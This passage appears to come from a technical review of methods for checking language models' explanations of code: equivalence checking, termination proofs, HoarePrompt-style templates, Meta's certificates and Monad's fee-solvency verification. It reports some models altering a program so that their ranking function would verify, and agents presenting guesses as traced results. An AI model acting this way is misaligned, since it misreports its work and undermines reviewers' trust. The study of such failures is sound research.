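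The summary figure of six out of eight errors caught comes from the last two rows. The checker also rejected three of the agent's 12 correct verdicts, or half of the six in which the agent rightly called programs equivalent. The vocabulary was too coarse for these cases. In one pair, a programmer had replaced a `switch` statement with an equivalent chain of `if` and `else`. The facts about the `switch` placed the variable on one line and the cases on others, and the vocabulary could not express the link between them.

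In the two errors that the checker missed, the agent had not fetched all the relevant code. One pair differed only by a call to a function named `value`. Without that function's body, the agent treated the call as a real change, and the checker missed the mistake because it used the same incomplete code.

The checker accepted only three of the 20 pairs as equivalent. A checker that rejected every pair would have caught the same six errors and missed the same two. The Datalog did better than that only on the three pairs it confirmed as equivalent.

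The way the checker caught the errors supports this reading. It rejected `has_value()` and `IsEmpty()` because their names differ, so it would also have rejected two interchangeable functions with different names. It rejected the string loops because the tests control each other in a different order. The facts don't include the case where `start` is beyond `len`, and the checker would have given the same answer if no caller could produce that case. A programmer would learn that the equivalence was unproved, which is useful, but not which input to worry about.

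The experiment also tested verdicts more than explanations. The facts came from the code that the agent had collected. Gemini wrote a new explanation in terms of those facts, but the checker did not use it. A correct verdict can rest on a wrong explanation. *SCRBench* (Saghatchian, Mahzoun and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap in accuracy between verdicts and explanations on small Python programs altered by one to five automatic edits. Mistral-Small-24B judged equivalence correctly for 94.7% of the pairs, but when the programs behaved differently, it identified the edit responsible only 54.4% of the time. For GPT-OSS-120B, the best model tested, the figures were 98.2% and 97.1%, so the gap can be small, at least on short programs and when the model chooses from a list of nine edits.

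Newer models still make some of the same mistakes. *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (2026) reports a test from May 2026 in which 14 models judged whether programs had certain properties, without first reasoning step by step. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised 92.0% of the violations, while four models recognised fewer than half. A language model then sorted the 1,069 violations the models missed. In 44% of them, the tested model had overlooked the edge case that triggers the bug, as Gemini did with the string loops. In another 27%, it had identified the bug and then wrongly dismissed it, much as Gemini did with the cache.

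On equivalence, however, the direction of the errors seems to have changed. *CodeWalk* (October 2026) tested GPT-5.6-Sol and Kimi-K3 on programs built from up to ten pairs of parts. GPT-5.6-Sol's accuracy fell from 98.8% with one pair to 72.3% with ten, and Kimi-K3 did about as well. Both still spotted nearly all real differences, but with ten pairs they recognised equivalent programs only about half the time. A checker like the one Sistla and colleagues built would be little help with these errors, because it also tends to miss equivalence.

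### Facts that nobody compared with the code

To establish its conclusion, an explanation must be accurate, meaning that the code implies its claims, and complete, meaning that those claims imply the conclusion. Sistla and colleagues recognise both requirements, but Soufflé tests only for completeness.

Suppose Gemini misreads line 2 of the program with `output` and writes `zero("d", 2)` instead of `nonzero("d", 2)`. Soufflé can then no longer derive `unsafe`, so the check supports the false answer that the program outputs only zeros. The argument is coherent but wrong about the code. Omitting the fact about d would have the same effect. *SymLift* (2026), which uses Soufflé to look for security flaws, also notes that the engine can reason only over the relations it receives.

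Sistla and colleagues' claim that their verifier is sound therefore holds only if the facts are true. In the equivalence experiment, the facts seem to have been more accurate than the verdicts. Gemini called the two cache programs equivalent, then correctly recorded that they set the size under different conditions. Perhaps going through the code line by line made the difference harder to explain away. But the same model writes the explanation and the facts, so if it misreads the code and repeats the mistake in the facts, the verifier will not catch it. To rule this out, software would have to compute the facts directly from the C++ code. Compilers already compute simple facts, such as where a function sets and reads its local variables, but pointers and missing library code make the general task hard.

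Some alternatives avoid formal claims. One is to have the model write its English argument to a fixed template. Another is to look for contradictions, as Nguyen Tung, Tian and colleagues did in *Detecting Incorrect LLM Explanations for Automated Program Repair* (October 2026). They labelled 1,756 explanations by hand, all from three systems that use language models to fix bugs. Their detector makes variants of the faulty program, some with the same bug and some with a different one. It prompts the model to explain how to fix each variant, then whether that explanation also applies to the original program. If the model has interpreted the bug correctly, its answers should be yes for the variants that share the bug and no for the others. On average, 92% of the explanations that the detector flagged were wrong, and it flagged 64% of the wrong ones. Like the Datalog check, this tests whether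 the model's statements are consistent with each other. Nguyen Tung and colleagues acknowledge that it can fail when a model's answers consistently support its mistake.

A verifier can check both implications if the model states its claim in a form that can be compared with the code. Charalambous, Menezes and colleagues did this for changes to C programs in *Partial Contracts Suffice* (July 2026). In their example, a function `shrink` should reduce the width and height of a box by 2. The old version reduces only the width, and a new version fixes this. Another function calls `shrink` and reads only the width. The question is whether the fix could affect that caller.

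A language model proposes a *contract* for the old version, consisting of a precondition, a postcondition and a list of what the function may modify. Here the postcondition says that the new width equals the old width minus 2 and does not constrain the height. The verifier first checks that every run of the old function satisfies the contract. It then replaces the old function with the contract and checks that every result the contract permits has the same width as the new function's result. A contract that gave the wrong width would fail the first check, while one that omitted the width would pass the first check but fail the second because it is incomplete.

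On a public collection of program pairs, the tool never certified a false equivalence, and it found nine pairs that the collection wrongly lists as equivalent. As with Hoare's P {Q} R, the guarantee covers only runs that finish, so a fix that made the new function loop forever could still pass.

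## Program termination: correct verdicts without valid proofs

The guarantee for the `shrink` example covered only runs that finish. Whether a program always finishes is a separate question, and it is a good one for testing explanations. The verdict is yes or no, so a model can get it right by luck, by habit or through a bad argument. The reason for the verdict can be written as a small formal object, which software can check without interpreting any English.

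Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program stops. Tools can still answer for many programs if they are allowed to give up on others.

### Evidence for stopping and for running forever

The usual way to prove that a loop stops is to find a *ranking function*, which assigns each state of the program a value that falls on every pass and cannot fall forever. In the summation program, n − i was a ranking function. The values need not be numbers. *Proving Programs Terminate using Well-Founded Orderings, Ramsey's Theorem, and Matrices* (Gasarch, 2011) presents a general theorem by Robert Floyd that allows values from any *well-founded* order, meaning one in which no sequence goes down forever. Conversely, every program that always stops has a ranking function, though perhaps a contrived one.

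Proving that a program can run forever requires a different kind of evidence, called a *witness*. *Termination Analysis of Linear-Constraint Programs* (2025) describes one common form, the *recurrent set*. This is a non-empty set of states in which every state has at least one possible next state that is also in the set. A program that can reach such a set can stay in it forever. For example, suppose a loop runs while i is between −5 and 5, and each pass moves i one step closer to 0, or leaves it unchanged if it is already 0. The state i = 0 is then a recurrent set by itself.

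### A right answer for a wrong reason

In the following loop, x and y are whole numbers of unlimited size, and the program may take either branch on each pass.

```
while x > 0 and y > 0 do
    either  x := x - 1;  y := any non-negative number
    or      y := y - 1
```

Suppose a model answers that the loop always stops "because x + y shrinks each time". The verdict is correct, but the reason is false. From (2, 1), the first branch can lead to (1, 100), which raises the sum from 3 to 101. The mistake is natural because the same argument works for similar loops. In one of Gasarch's examples, each pass raises one of three variables by 1 and lowers the other two by 1, so the sum falls by 1.

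A valid proof orders the pairs (x, y) *lexicographically*, first by x and then, if the x values are equal, by y, so (1, 100) is smaller than (2, 1). The first branch lowers x, which makes the pair smaller whatever happens to y. The second leaves x unchanged and lowers y, which also makes the pair smaller. Neither variable can become negative, because a pass begins only when both are at least 1. The pair cannot keep getting smaller forever, because x can fall only finitely many times and y can only count down in between.

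No weight on x is large enough to make a sum such as 1,000x + y a valid ranking function, and no other formula f whose values are non-negative whole numbers works either. Let k be f(2, 1). The loop can go from (2, 1) to (1, k + 1), so f(1, k + 1) must be less than k. But from (1, k + 1) the loop can make k passes that count y down to 1, and f must fall by at least 1 on each pass without becoming negative. So f(1, k + 1) must also be at least k, which is a contradiction. A prover that starts from the model's explanation therefore has to replace the sum with a different kind of ranking function.

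### Verdicts and witnesses on 2,328 C programs

*LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé et al., January 2026) reports how well five models judge whether programs terminate. The models examined 2,328 existing C programs from the 2025 International Competition on Software Verification, ranging from artificial test cases to real-world software. About 66% of the programs stop on every input, so a model that always answered "terminates" would have been right about two-thirds of the time.

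The models could also answer "unknown". If they answered that a program might run forever, they had to supply a witness in the competition's format. The witness is a graph whose nodes are program states and whose edges are lines of code, with a cycle that the program can follow forever. UAutomizer, a verification tool that also competes, checked whether each graph described a possible infinite run.

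Sultan and colleagues used the competition's scoring. A correct "terminates" earned two points, and a correct "does not terminate" earned one, but only with a valid witness. The penalty was 16 points for a wrong "does not terminate" and 32 for a wrong "terminates". The highest possible total was 4,079.

| Model or tool | Score | Correct non-termination verdicts with a valid witness |
|---|---|---|
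| PROTON (tool) | 3,685 | |
| GPT-5 | 3,520 | 41.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3,448 | 40.7% |
| UAutomizer (tool) | 3,334 | |
| CWM (Meta) | 3,129 | 30.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2,895 | 24.8% |
| AProVE (tool) | 2,219 | |
| GPT-4o | 546 | 27.3% |

The three tools were the best in the 2025 competition, and the competition's results page lists them in the same order for 2026 (SV-COMP, 2026). The models' scores come from a procedure that counted a verdict only if ten answers agreed and otherwise recorded "unknown". With single answers, GPT-5 scored 3,211 and Claude 2,737, both below UAutomizer.

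Even single verdicts from GPT-5 were very accurate, with F1 scores of 0.98 for programs that stop and 0.97 for those that may not. F1 has a maximum of 1 and falls with both missed cases and false alarms. Yet UAutomizer accepted the witness for only 41.4% of GPT-5's correct non-termination verdicts.

For programs that stop, the study provides no evidence about the models' reasons, because the models did not have to give any. A model that answered correctly would have earned the full two points whether it had reasoned that x + y shrinks each time or had guessed.

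Performance fell as programs got longer. Programs in which GPT-5 correctly reported an infinite run averaged about 4,900 tokens (word fragments) when the model's witness was valid and about 10,400 when it was not. Programs in which it missed an infinite run averaged about 13,500. Sultan and colleagues caution that length is only a rough measure of complexity. For instance, GPT-5 failed on 15% of the multi-threaded programs but on almost none of those that tested simple loops, arrays or recursion.

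Verdicts this accurate are useful to a prover because they indicate whether to look for a ranking function or a witness. But they are little evidence that the explanation behind them can guide the proof, and many evaluations of code reasoning measure only the verdicts. For example, Ugare and Chandra of Meta grade only the final answer in *Agentic Code Reasoning* (2026), since checking each step would take expert review.

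### Whether the format was to blame

A defender of the models could reply that they knew why the programs ran forever and merely failed to draw the graph. Sultan and colleagues did separate out malformed files. GPT-5 produced none, while the rate was 5% for Claude and 25% for CWM. They attribute most of the other failures to the content of the witness, but a well-formed graph can also be wrong because a model struggled to express a correct idea. One of their examples shows how:

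```
while (i < 0) {
    if (i != -5) {
        i = i + 1;
    }
}
```

If i starts at −5 or below, it climbs to −5 and stays there. CWM explained this correctly in English in one run and gave the exact condition, i ≤ −5. In another run, it drew a graph whose cycle passes through `i = i + 1`, although the program skips that line once i is −5. A valid graph from another attempt differs only in its last edge, which points to the loop's closing brace. The invalid graph might reflect a misunderstanding or an inability to depict a pass in which nothing changes.

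To test a simpler format, Sultan and colleagues asked for a logical condition that describes exactly which inputs make a program run forever. On 40 short programs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the right condition 87% of the time and a valid graph 80% of the time. The graph format therefore seems to lower the success rate, but it cannot by itself explain the 41% on the whole benchmark, where the programs were longer and harder. Allowing three attempts raised the figures to 96% for conditions and 83% for graphs. CWM and Qwen also reached 83% for graphs, so all three models may have failed on the same few programs because UAutomizer could not confirm any graph for them. The competition accepts a witness if any of several checkers confirms it, which suggests that the 41% is somewhat too low.

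The simpler format also has limits as evidence. Its prompt revealed that the program could run forever, and a condition such as i ≤ −5 specifies when the loop runs forever but not why. The researchers also compared the condition with human answers, not with the program. The format still exposed some real misunderstandings. On 40 further programs with products and squares, Claude's first-attempt success rate fell to 77%, although all its answers were well-formed. Its main mistakes were omitting restrictions that the program imposes before the loop and describing only some of the inputs that cause an infinite run.

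The study therefore cannot show how many of the rejected witnesses came from models that had a valid reason. To find out, someone would have to read the models' reasoning or have them express the same reason in several formats.

### Newer models and ranking functions

Li, Hu and colleagues later tested the reasons for termination that Sultan and colleagues had not asked for, in *Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination* (October 2026). They used 358 single-loop C programs from public benchmarks, all known to stop. The model had to add a ranking function to each program as assertions, statements that must be true whenever execution reaches them, and UAutomizer checked them. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash succeeded on 302 programs at the first attempt and on 333 after up to five rounds of feedback. On a subset of 170 programs, DeepSeek solved 161, GPT-5.5 solved 163 and Claude Opus 4.7 solved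 160.

So current models can usually find a valid reason why a simple loop stops. This does not show that the gap between correct verdicts and valid proofs has closed for long programs or for witnesses of infinite runs. The models may also have seen some of these benchmarks in training.

Li and colleagues also use a loop to illustrate several ways an answer can fail. The loop runs while x > 0, and each pass subtracts y from x and then adds 1 to y. In English, the loop ends because y grows until it is positive, and from then on x falls. The corresponding ranking function has two phases, with −y decreasing in the first and x in the second.

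One faulty answer used x − 2 for the second phase. With x = 1 and y = 1 the loop still runs, but −y and x − 2 are both −1, so neither phase applies. UAutomizer found this counterexample, and the model corrected the formula. Another answer had the right formulas but did not assert that x must decrease in the second phase. A third changed the program so that x decreased by 1 on each pass, and gave a ranking function that was valid only for the altered program.

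Across the 170 programs, the checks found five answers whose assertions failed, 16 that were incomplete and three that had altered the program. The incomplete answers support the defender's reply, since a model can have a valid ranking function and still leave out part of what the proof requires. Li and colleagues also had the model give only the formulas, which software then turned into assertions. First-attempt successes rose from 302 to 312, a modest gain they think may partly reflect memorised benchmarks. In at least three further cases, the model's ranking function was valid and well-formed, but UAutomizer took longer than the permitted minute to verify it.

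*LLM-Guided Loop Bound Generation for Program Termination Verification*, presented in 2026, also makes the model's task easier by asking only for an upper limit on the number of loop passes, because a full proof is fragile. A formal checker does the rest. The system proved that 152 of 171 programs stop. For the loop with x and y above, however, no formula in the starting values can give such a limit, because the program can reset y to any number.

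Some failures clearly go beyond format. In *Feedback & Synthesis in LLM-Assisted Termination Proofs*, Medley and Manolios (2026) had models write ranking functions for the theorem prover ACL2s. The larger model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, made more errors of form, such as unbalanced parentheses, than errors in the proof itself. But when the researchers joined two functions into one, with a switch that decides which of them runs, the model often failed to prove that the combination stops, even though it could handle each part separately. Adding the ranking functions of the two parts gives a valid one for the whole, but explaining the construction in the prompt made little difference.

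The remedy was to have ACL2s divide each function into its loops, the model find a ranking function for each loop, and ACL2s assemble the proof. This solved 39% more problems than the model did alone. A proof skeleton is largely meant to divide a proof into parts, and in this experiment the prover did that more reliably than the model.

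## English arguments written to a fixed form

Several research groups have used prompts to make models structure their English arguments like proofs. This avoids translation into a formal language, which caused many of the failures in the Datalog experiment. But it also means there is no proof checker to reject a false step.

### Describing the program's state after each step

*HoarePrompt* (Bouras, Dai and colleagues, 2025) replaces the formulas in Hoare's notation with English sentences. In one example, the precondition is "x is a full name", the Python statement `x = x.split()[0]` keeps only the first word, and the postcondition is "x is a first name". Such sentences are easy to compare with a requirement written in English, but a verifier couldn't use them because "full name" has no formal definition. The postcondition is also false for some names, such as that of the novelist Liu Cixin,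 whose family name comes first.

HoarePrompt, which dates from March 2025, works in three stages. First, a model reads the task description and identifies which inputs are valid. Next, it goes through the program and describes, after each statement or small group of statements, all the states the program could be in at that point. Each description serves as the precondition for the next piece of code. At an `if`, the model describes the two branches separately and merges the results. Finally, HoarePrompt inserts the main descriptions into the program as comments, and the model judges whether the annotated program meets the requirement.

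The comments can make a model much more likely to detect a bug. One program was supposed to find the largest product of any sublist of a list, but a wrongly indented line made it update its best result only once, after the loop had ended. Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from Alibaba, detected the bug in 35% of 60 attempts without the comments and in 85% with them.

For loops, HoarePrompt borrows an idea from *k-induction*, in which a verifier proves that a property holds for the first k passes, and that whenever it holds for k passes in a row, it also holds for the next. The following loop, simplified from an example in the paper, finds the smallest difference between the first element of a list and any later element.

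```
min_diff := infinity
for i := 1 to n - 1 do
    min_diff := min(min_diff, |a[i] - a[0]|)
```

When Qwen2.5-72B had to describe the whole loop at once, it wrote that `min_diff` was the smallest difference between any two *consecutive* elements. For the list 10, 4, 5, 17, that would be 1, the difference between 4 and 5. The loop returns 5, the difference between 10 and 5.

HoarePrompt avoids this mistake by unrolling the loop, which means having the model describe the first three passes separately. For the loop above, correct descriptions would be:

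1. `min_diff` is |a[1] − a[0]|.
2. `min_diff` is the smaller of |a[1] − a[0]| and |a[2] − a[0]|.
3. `min_diff` is the smallest of |a[1] − a[0]|, |a[2] − a[0]| and |a[3] − a[0]|.

The model then received its three descriptions as examples, and this time it described the whole loop correctly. Unrolling a single pass had not helped. In the simple version, this is probably because the first element is also the preceding one after one pass, so the wrong and right descriptions both fit.

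Bouras and colleagues call this *few-shot-driven k-induction*, where "few-shot" means giving a model a few examples. It leaves out the step that makes k-induction a proof, which is to show that the pattern continues after the third pass, so the model is extrapolating. It also produces a postcondition for the loop, whereas a prover needs an invariant. Here the invariant is easy to find, namely that `min_diff` is the smallest difference between a[0] and any of a[1] to a[i]. But in the summation program, the state after three passes is i = 3 and s = 6, and a model could easily continue that pattern to the right total without mentioning that i ≤ n.

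### Better verdicts from weak models

To test the system, Bouras and colleagues collected 645 human-written solutions to problems from Codeforces programming contests in the first half of 2024. Half were wrong, and many of those were near misses, such as the last failed attempt before a correct one. Three Qwen2.5 models judged each solution, and the researchers compared the verdicts with those of Codeforces' tests. The table gives the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 if every verdict is right and about 0 for guessing.

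| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 0.055 | 0.137 | 0.169 |
| Question plus "think step by step" | 0.085 | 0.123 | 0.193 |
| Running tests that the model writes | 0.109 | 0.096 | 0.131 |
| HoarePrompt without unrolling | 0.119 | 0.158 | 0.231 |
| HoarePrompt | 0.159 | 0.231 | 0.259 |

HoarePrompt was the best method for every model. On average, its MCC was 62% higher than that of step-by-step prompting, but both scores were low. With the largest model, HoarePrompt accepted 67% of the correct programs and 41% of the faulty ones. It also used about 62 times as many tokens as step-by-step prompting.

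Bouras and colleagues describe the output as structured informal proofs and suggest it could be a first step towards formal ones. This is close to Gross's idea of a skeleton, with the advantage that the claims are already attached to particular lines of code. However, the main experiment graded only the verdicts, so it doesn't show how many of the state descriptions were true.

*Inferring Code Correctness from Specification* (Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) gives an example of a false description that HoarePrompt wrote for a correct program. The program computes how many letters of a word must change so that no two neighbouring letters are equal or adjacent in the alphabet. Whenever it finds such a pair, it adds 1 to the result and skips the next pair. For "abc" it returns 1, because changing the b is enough. HoarePrompt described the result as the largest number of consecutive characters in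 which neighbours differ by at most 1, which for "abc" would be 3. The description ignores the skipping, which is the central idea of the program, so anyone who built a proof on it would have to start again.

Tambon and Papadakis used three open models, newer than Qwen2.5 but still small, and ran HoarePrompt without unrolling. On Codeforces problems, it did better than step-by-step prompting with two of the models and worse with the third. On LiveCodeBench, another set of contest problems, it did worse with all three. Their own method had a higher MCC than HoarePrompt in all six comparisons, although they chose its cut-off score on the same data. That method gives the model the requirement, an input and the program's actual output, but not the code, and has it judge whether the output is right. This is a sensible way to find bugs, but it doesn't produce an explanation of why the code works,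 so it gives a prover nothing to use.

In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) rebuilt HoarePrompt for C and ran it in October 2026 on 557 programs adapted from human-written contest solutions. Unrolling had helped every model in 2025, but here it lowered the MCC from 0.81 to 0.41 with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, and raised the share of faulty programs that GPT-5.5 accepted from 6% to 34%. It also halved DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score. The researchers did not ask GPT-5.5 directly about the same programs, so it is unclear whether HoarePrompt's structure contributed to the 0.81.

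Wang and colleagues also had GPT-5.5 write formal specifications for these programs, and the verifier Frama-C checked the code against them. The best version of this method scored −0.38, worse than guessing. One reason is that Frama-C could verify only a third of the correct programs against the specifications. The other is that the scoring was stricter than for HoarePrompt, which is part of why English looks better in this comparison. When a program was faulty, a formal specification counted as a success only if tests indicated that it captured the requirement, while HoarePrompt only had to answer "incorrect" and nobody graded its argument.

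### Arguments that end in a test

In *FM-Agent*, Ding, Wang and Chen (2026) applied the same kind of reasoning to whole systems. In April 2026 they examined four systems that coding agents had written. The largest was a 143,000-line C compiler by Anthropic's Claude. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote an English specification for each function and then reasoned through the function's code, describing the program's state as it went.

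The specifications came mainly from the code that calls each function, because a specification based on the function's own code tends to repeat its bugs. In the compiler, for example, a function that recognises C keywords first rejects any word that does not begin with one of 16 characters. These do not include n, so the function rejects the keyword `nullptr`. When Claude wrote a specification from the function's own code, it made the 16 characters part of the requirement. The specification based on the callers required the function to recognise every reserved keyword. At the early rejection, the reasoning had established only that the word began with some other character. This does not imply that the word is not a keyword, so FM-Agent reported a possible bug and wrote a short C program that triggered it.

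FM-Agent found 522 new bugs in total and confirmed each with a test that it generated within ten attempts. It found 339 of them in the compiler, where a simplified version found 57. The simplified version took specifications from the functions' own code and also asked directly whether each function met its specification, so it is unknown how much the step-by-step argument alone contributed.

These tests check an English argument only if it concludes that there is a bug. If Claude concludes that a function is correct, FM-Agent accepts the conclusion without a test, so the arguments that could guide a proof of correctness go unchecked. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that FM-Agent is not sound.

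*CodeGrad*, a system from August 2025, relies even more on models checking each other. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, write a program and a second model, either Qwen3-1.7B or GPT-4.1-mini, criticise it. The first model then had to revise the program and supply an English "proof" that the revision met requirements such as covering edge cases and running efficiently. A step named VERIFY accepts or rejects the revision, but the paper does not explain what carries it out. The process ends when the critic finds no more faults, or after two rounds, so the only judge the paper identifies is the second language model.

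The share of problems solved on HumanEval, a standard set of short Python exercises, rose from 69.5% to 88.4% with GPT-4.1-mini as a critic that could also run code. HumanEval tests the programs, not the proofs. Zhang and colleagues did not try the system without the proofs, so criticism from a stronger model might account for the whole gain.

### Meta's certificates

The most detailed form comes from a March 2026 paper by Ugare and Chandra, which they presented at a workshop that June. In their method, which they call *semi-formal reasoning*, an agent must complete a *certificate*, an English argument with compulsory parts, before it may give a verdict.

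Its main task is to compare two patches (sets of changes to a program's source code) meant to fix the same bug. The patches count as equivalent if each test in the project's test suite either passes with both or fails with both. The agent can search and read the project's files and run small Python scripts of its own to see how the language behaves, but it cannot run the project's code.

One pair of patches was for Django, a widely used framework for building websites in Python. A function should return the last two digits of a year, and it went wrong for years before 1000. These were the two proposed fixes:

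```
return format(self.data.year, "04d")[-2:]     # patch 1
return '%02d' % (self.data.year % 100)        # patch 2
```

For the year 476, Python's built-in `format` function pads the number to "0476", whose last two characters are "76". Patch 2 takes the remainder of 476 after division by 100, which is also 76. An agent without the template reasoned this way and called the patches equivalent. Testing the two expressions in a small script outside Django would only have strengthened its belief, since they do give the same result there.

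But the file that the patches change, `dateformat.py`, defines its own `format` function. Python looks for a name in the surrounding file before the built-in functions, so patch 1 calls Django's version. That version takes a date and treats the `d` in "04d" as the day of the month. The number 476 has no day, so the program stops with an error. The agent with the template discovered this by looking up the definition.

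The table shows the parts of the certificate, with the Django case in abridged form.

| Part | What the agent has to write | Django case |
|---|---|---|
| Premises | what each patch changes, and what the tests check | patch 1 uses `format` and patch 2 uses `%`; a test covers years before 1000 |
| Traces | for each test and each patch, whether the test passes, with the path through the code that explains why | patch 1 calls the `format` on line 340 and fails; patch 2 returns "76" |
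| Counterexample | a test whose result differs, or a reason why there is none | the test for years before 1000 fails only with patch 1 |
| Conclusion | a verdict that follows from the definition of equivalence | not equivalent |

The template helped even though it doesn't mention names that hide other names. The agent had to state in its trace what each call does, and it read the source to find out.

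### What the template improved

Ugare and Chandra first tried the method on 170 pairs of patches that various coding agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bugs in Python projects. They deliberately chose difficult pairs, including some in which the patches looked alike but only one fixed the bug. Claude Opus 4.5, a model from 2025, judged 78.2% of the pairs correctly with an ordinary prompt and 88.8% with the template. With the template, it took an average of 28 steps instead of 10.

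The template improved accuracy mainly on equivalent pairs, although the Django case suggests that its main benefit is finding hidden differences. Accuracy rose from 78.0% to 93.0% on equivalent pairs and only from 78.6% to 82.9% on the others. These percentages fit 100 equivalent pairs and 70 non-equivalent ones. With those totals, the agent got 18 more pairs right, of which 15 were equivalent pairs that it had previously called different. It caught only three more real differences and still missed 12. For someone who wants a proof, fewer false alarms are useful because less good code is rejected. A missed difference is worse because it leads to an attempt to prove something false.

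A second trial used 200 patches written by an agent running on Gemini 3 Pro, half of them correct. The verifying agent compared each patch with the project's official fix and could read the tests for the bug. Opus 4.5 reached 93% with the template, 87% without it, and 86% when it answered from only the two patches and the problem description. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 84.5% to 91.5%. A simple measure of textual similarity reached 73%, with its threshold tuned on the same patches. Running the tests instead would require setting up a working environment for every project. Ugare and Chandra hope that the agent's verdicts can replace test runs when companies train coding models, where a somewhat unreliable answer may be good enough.

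The results on two other tasks were less consistent. RubberDuckBench has 15 questions about existing code in Python, Java and C++. With the template, Opus improved from 78.3% to 87.0%, a gain of little more than one question, and Sonnet from 84.2% to 84.8%. In fault localisation, the agent sees a failing test and has to name the faulty lines, in this case in Java projects from the Defects4J collection. On 43 bugs in fairly small programs, Opus included every faulty region in its first five guesses for 60.5% of the bugs without the template and 72.1% with it. On a sample of 90 bugs, Opus's gain shrank to 4.5 percentage points, or four bugs, and Sonnet did slightly worse with the template.

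A trace can improve an agent's explanation as well as its verdict, as one of the Java bugs shows. In Mockito, a testing library, a function that looks up type variables kept calling itself until it crashed. Without the template, the agent blamed that function. With the template, it traced how the program fills the table that the function reads. It found that, for a type defined in terms of itself, an earlier function had overwritten a safe entry with one in which the variable T pointed to T, so each lookup of T led to another. A proof that the lookup terminates would require that no entry point back to itself, and the agent's trace located the line that violates this condition.

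### Whether the form prevents unsupported claims

Ugare and Chandra say that with a certificate, "the agent cannot skip cases or make unsupported claims". Their own analysis of the errors contradicts this. Among the wrong verdicts on the 200 patches, they found three main causes:

- The agent assumed what a function did without tracing it fully, although the instructions required a trace.
- It guessed the behaviour of outside libraries from the names of their functions when it could not see the source.
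- It noticed a real difference between the patches and wrongly decided that no test would be affected.

Gemini made much the same mistakes when it explained C++ code without a template. The certificate seems to have made them rarer, but it can't rule them out, because it is only an instruction in a prompt. A model can write a guess in the space for a trace, and no software compares what it writes with the code. Software could easily check some entries, such as a claim that line 340 defines a function called `format`. It would be much harder to check that a trace covers every relevant path.

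A template helps least when the agent doesn't have a function's source, because the agent can't trace the function and must either guess what it does or leave the entry open. Guessing from names can be reasonable, and Liu and colleagues point out that people do it too, for instance when they take a variable called `randlen` to be the length of the string `randstr`. But some standard C functions break the usual conventions. For example, `strncpy`, which copies text, may leave out the zero that normally marks the end. A proof could still use such a guess if the certificate labelled it as an assumption, since someone could then check it or add it to the precondition. If the agent reports the guess as the result of a trace, readers can't tell that it needs checking.

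Filling in the form can also make a wrong answer more convincing. One of the RubberDuckBench questions was whether a program needed its check for a missing build directory. The agent traced five functions, found a way for the directory's name to be empty and concluded that the check was necessary. It missed that code that runs later in the program already handles an empty name. Everything it found was relevant, and a reader who followed the trace would probably have agreed with the conclusion.

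For a human reviewer, a certificate has the advantage over ordinary prose of showing which claim depends on which piece of code. Ugare and Chandra expect it to be easier to check than the full record of an agent's steps, but they did not test this with reviewers. They graded only the verdicts on the patches, so the 93% does not directly measure how many certificates were sound, and they acknowledge that an agent may reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. In the termination study, the gap between correct verdicts and valid witnesses was wide. The RubberDuckBench scores reflect the reasoning somewhat more directly, because Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 compared whole answers with experts' marking schemes. An ordinary answer about a C++ lookup table lost marks for suggesting that an invalid key might occur, which the agent with the template had ruled out by tracing where the keys came from.

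Even a flawless certificate for two patches would not prove either one correct. It covers a fixed list of tests, so the agent can follow each execution to its end and never needs a loop invariant. The full template limits the agent to edge cases that existing tests exercise. If one of the Django patches had failed for the year 3 and no test used a year below 10, the right answer under these rules would still have been "equivalent".

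## Proof sketches and missed bugs in a blockchain client

A single transaction that cannot pay its fee can halt Monad, a blockchain whose client software Category Labs develops. The company therefore wanted a guarantee that did not depend on which cases the tests cover. *Finding Bugs that Frontier Models Miss* (2026) describes how the company verified parts of the client and how well language models found the bugs that came to light. In one trial, Claude Opus 4.8 had to justify a faulty function and then look for a counterexample in the same chat.

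Category Labs' engineers seem to have written most of the designs and C++ code, so the models were mostly judging other people's work. The company is also reporting on its own product and uses the report to recruit verification engineers, but it links to transcripts of most of the chats.

### Fees and the reserve balance

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly. They add transactions in batches called blocks, and the sender of each transaction pays a fee. *Consensus* is the process by which the computers agree on the next block, and *execution* carries out the transactions and updates the balances. On the Monad blockchain, consensus does not wait for execution. According to Monad's *Reserve Balance*, consensus needs only the balances from three blocks earlier.

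This makes the system faster, but consensus could accept a transaction from someone who has run out of money. Suppose consensus is considering block 4, and Alice had 110 MON (Monad's currency) after block 1. She might not be able to pay even a 1 MON fee, because she may have spent everything in block 2. Reading the transactions in blocks 2 and 3 is not enough to tell whether she did, because people can *delegate* their accounts to a program. Anyone's transaction can then trigger the program, and nobody knows how much it will pay out until it runs.

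Monad therefore sets aside part of each balance, the *reserve balance*, for fees. Execution cancels any transaction that would take an account below 10 MON for a purpose other than fees. Consensus can then accept transactions from an account as long as the total fees of those awaiting execution don't exceed 10 MON or the last known balance, whichever is lower. As an exception, a transaction can empty an account that has not recently been delegated and has sent nothing else in the last three blocks. In that case, consensus can calculate from the transaction itself how much will be left.

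Category Labs proved *fee solvency*, the property that any transaction that consensus accepts can pay at least its fee when it executes. *Reserve Balance for Asynchronous Execution in EVM*, a post on Monad's forum, credits the Rocq proofs to Abhishek Anand and outlines the argument. The argument goes through the accepted transactions one at a time and shows that consensus never overestimates what an account has left for fees. This claim about consensus plays the role of a loop invariant, so a complete justification of the design would have to include it.

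The proof covers a mathematical model of the design and assumes seven properties of the code that runs the transactions. Category Labs later proved that the C++ function for the execution check matches the model. It has not yet verified the consensus check, which is in Rust.

Writing the model exposed a bug before there was any code. In the design document, execution checked only the sender's balance. But Bob could send a transaction that triggered the program controlling Alice's account and emptied the account. If consensus had already accepted a transaction from Alice, she could no longer pay for it. On June 5, 2026, Category Labs asked Claude Opus 4.8 to review the original document. Claude missed this bug but found another, perhaps subtler bug in the exception for emptying accounts. Engineers had already found that one by reading the document.

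### A proof sketch for a faulty function

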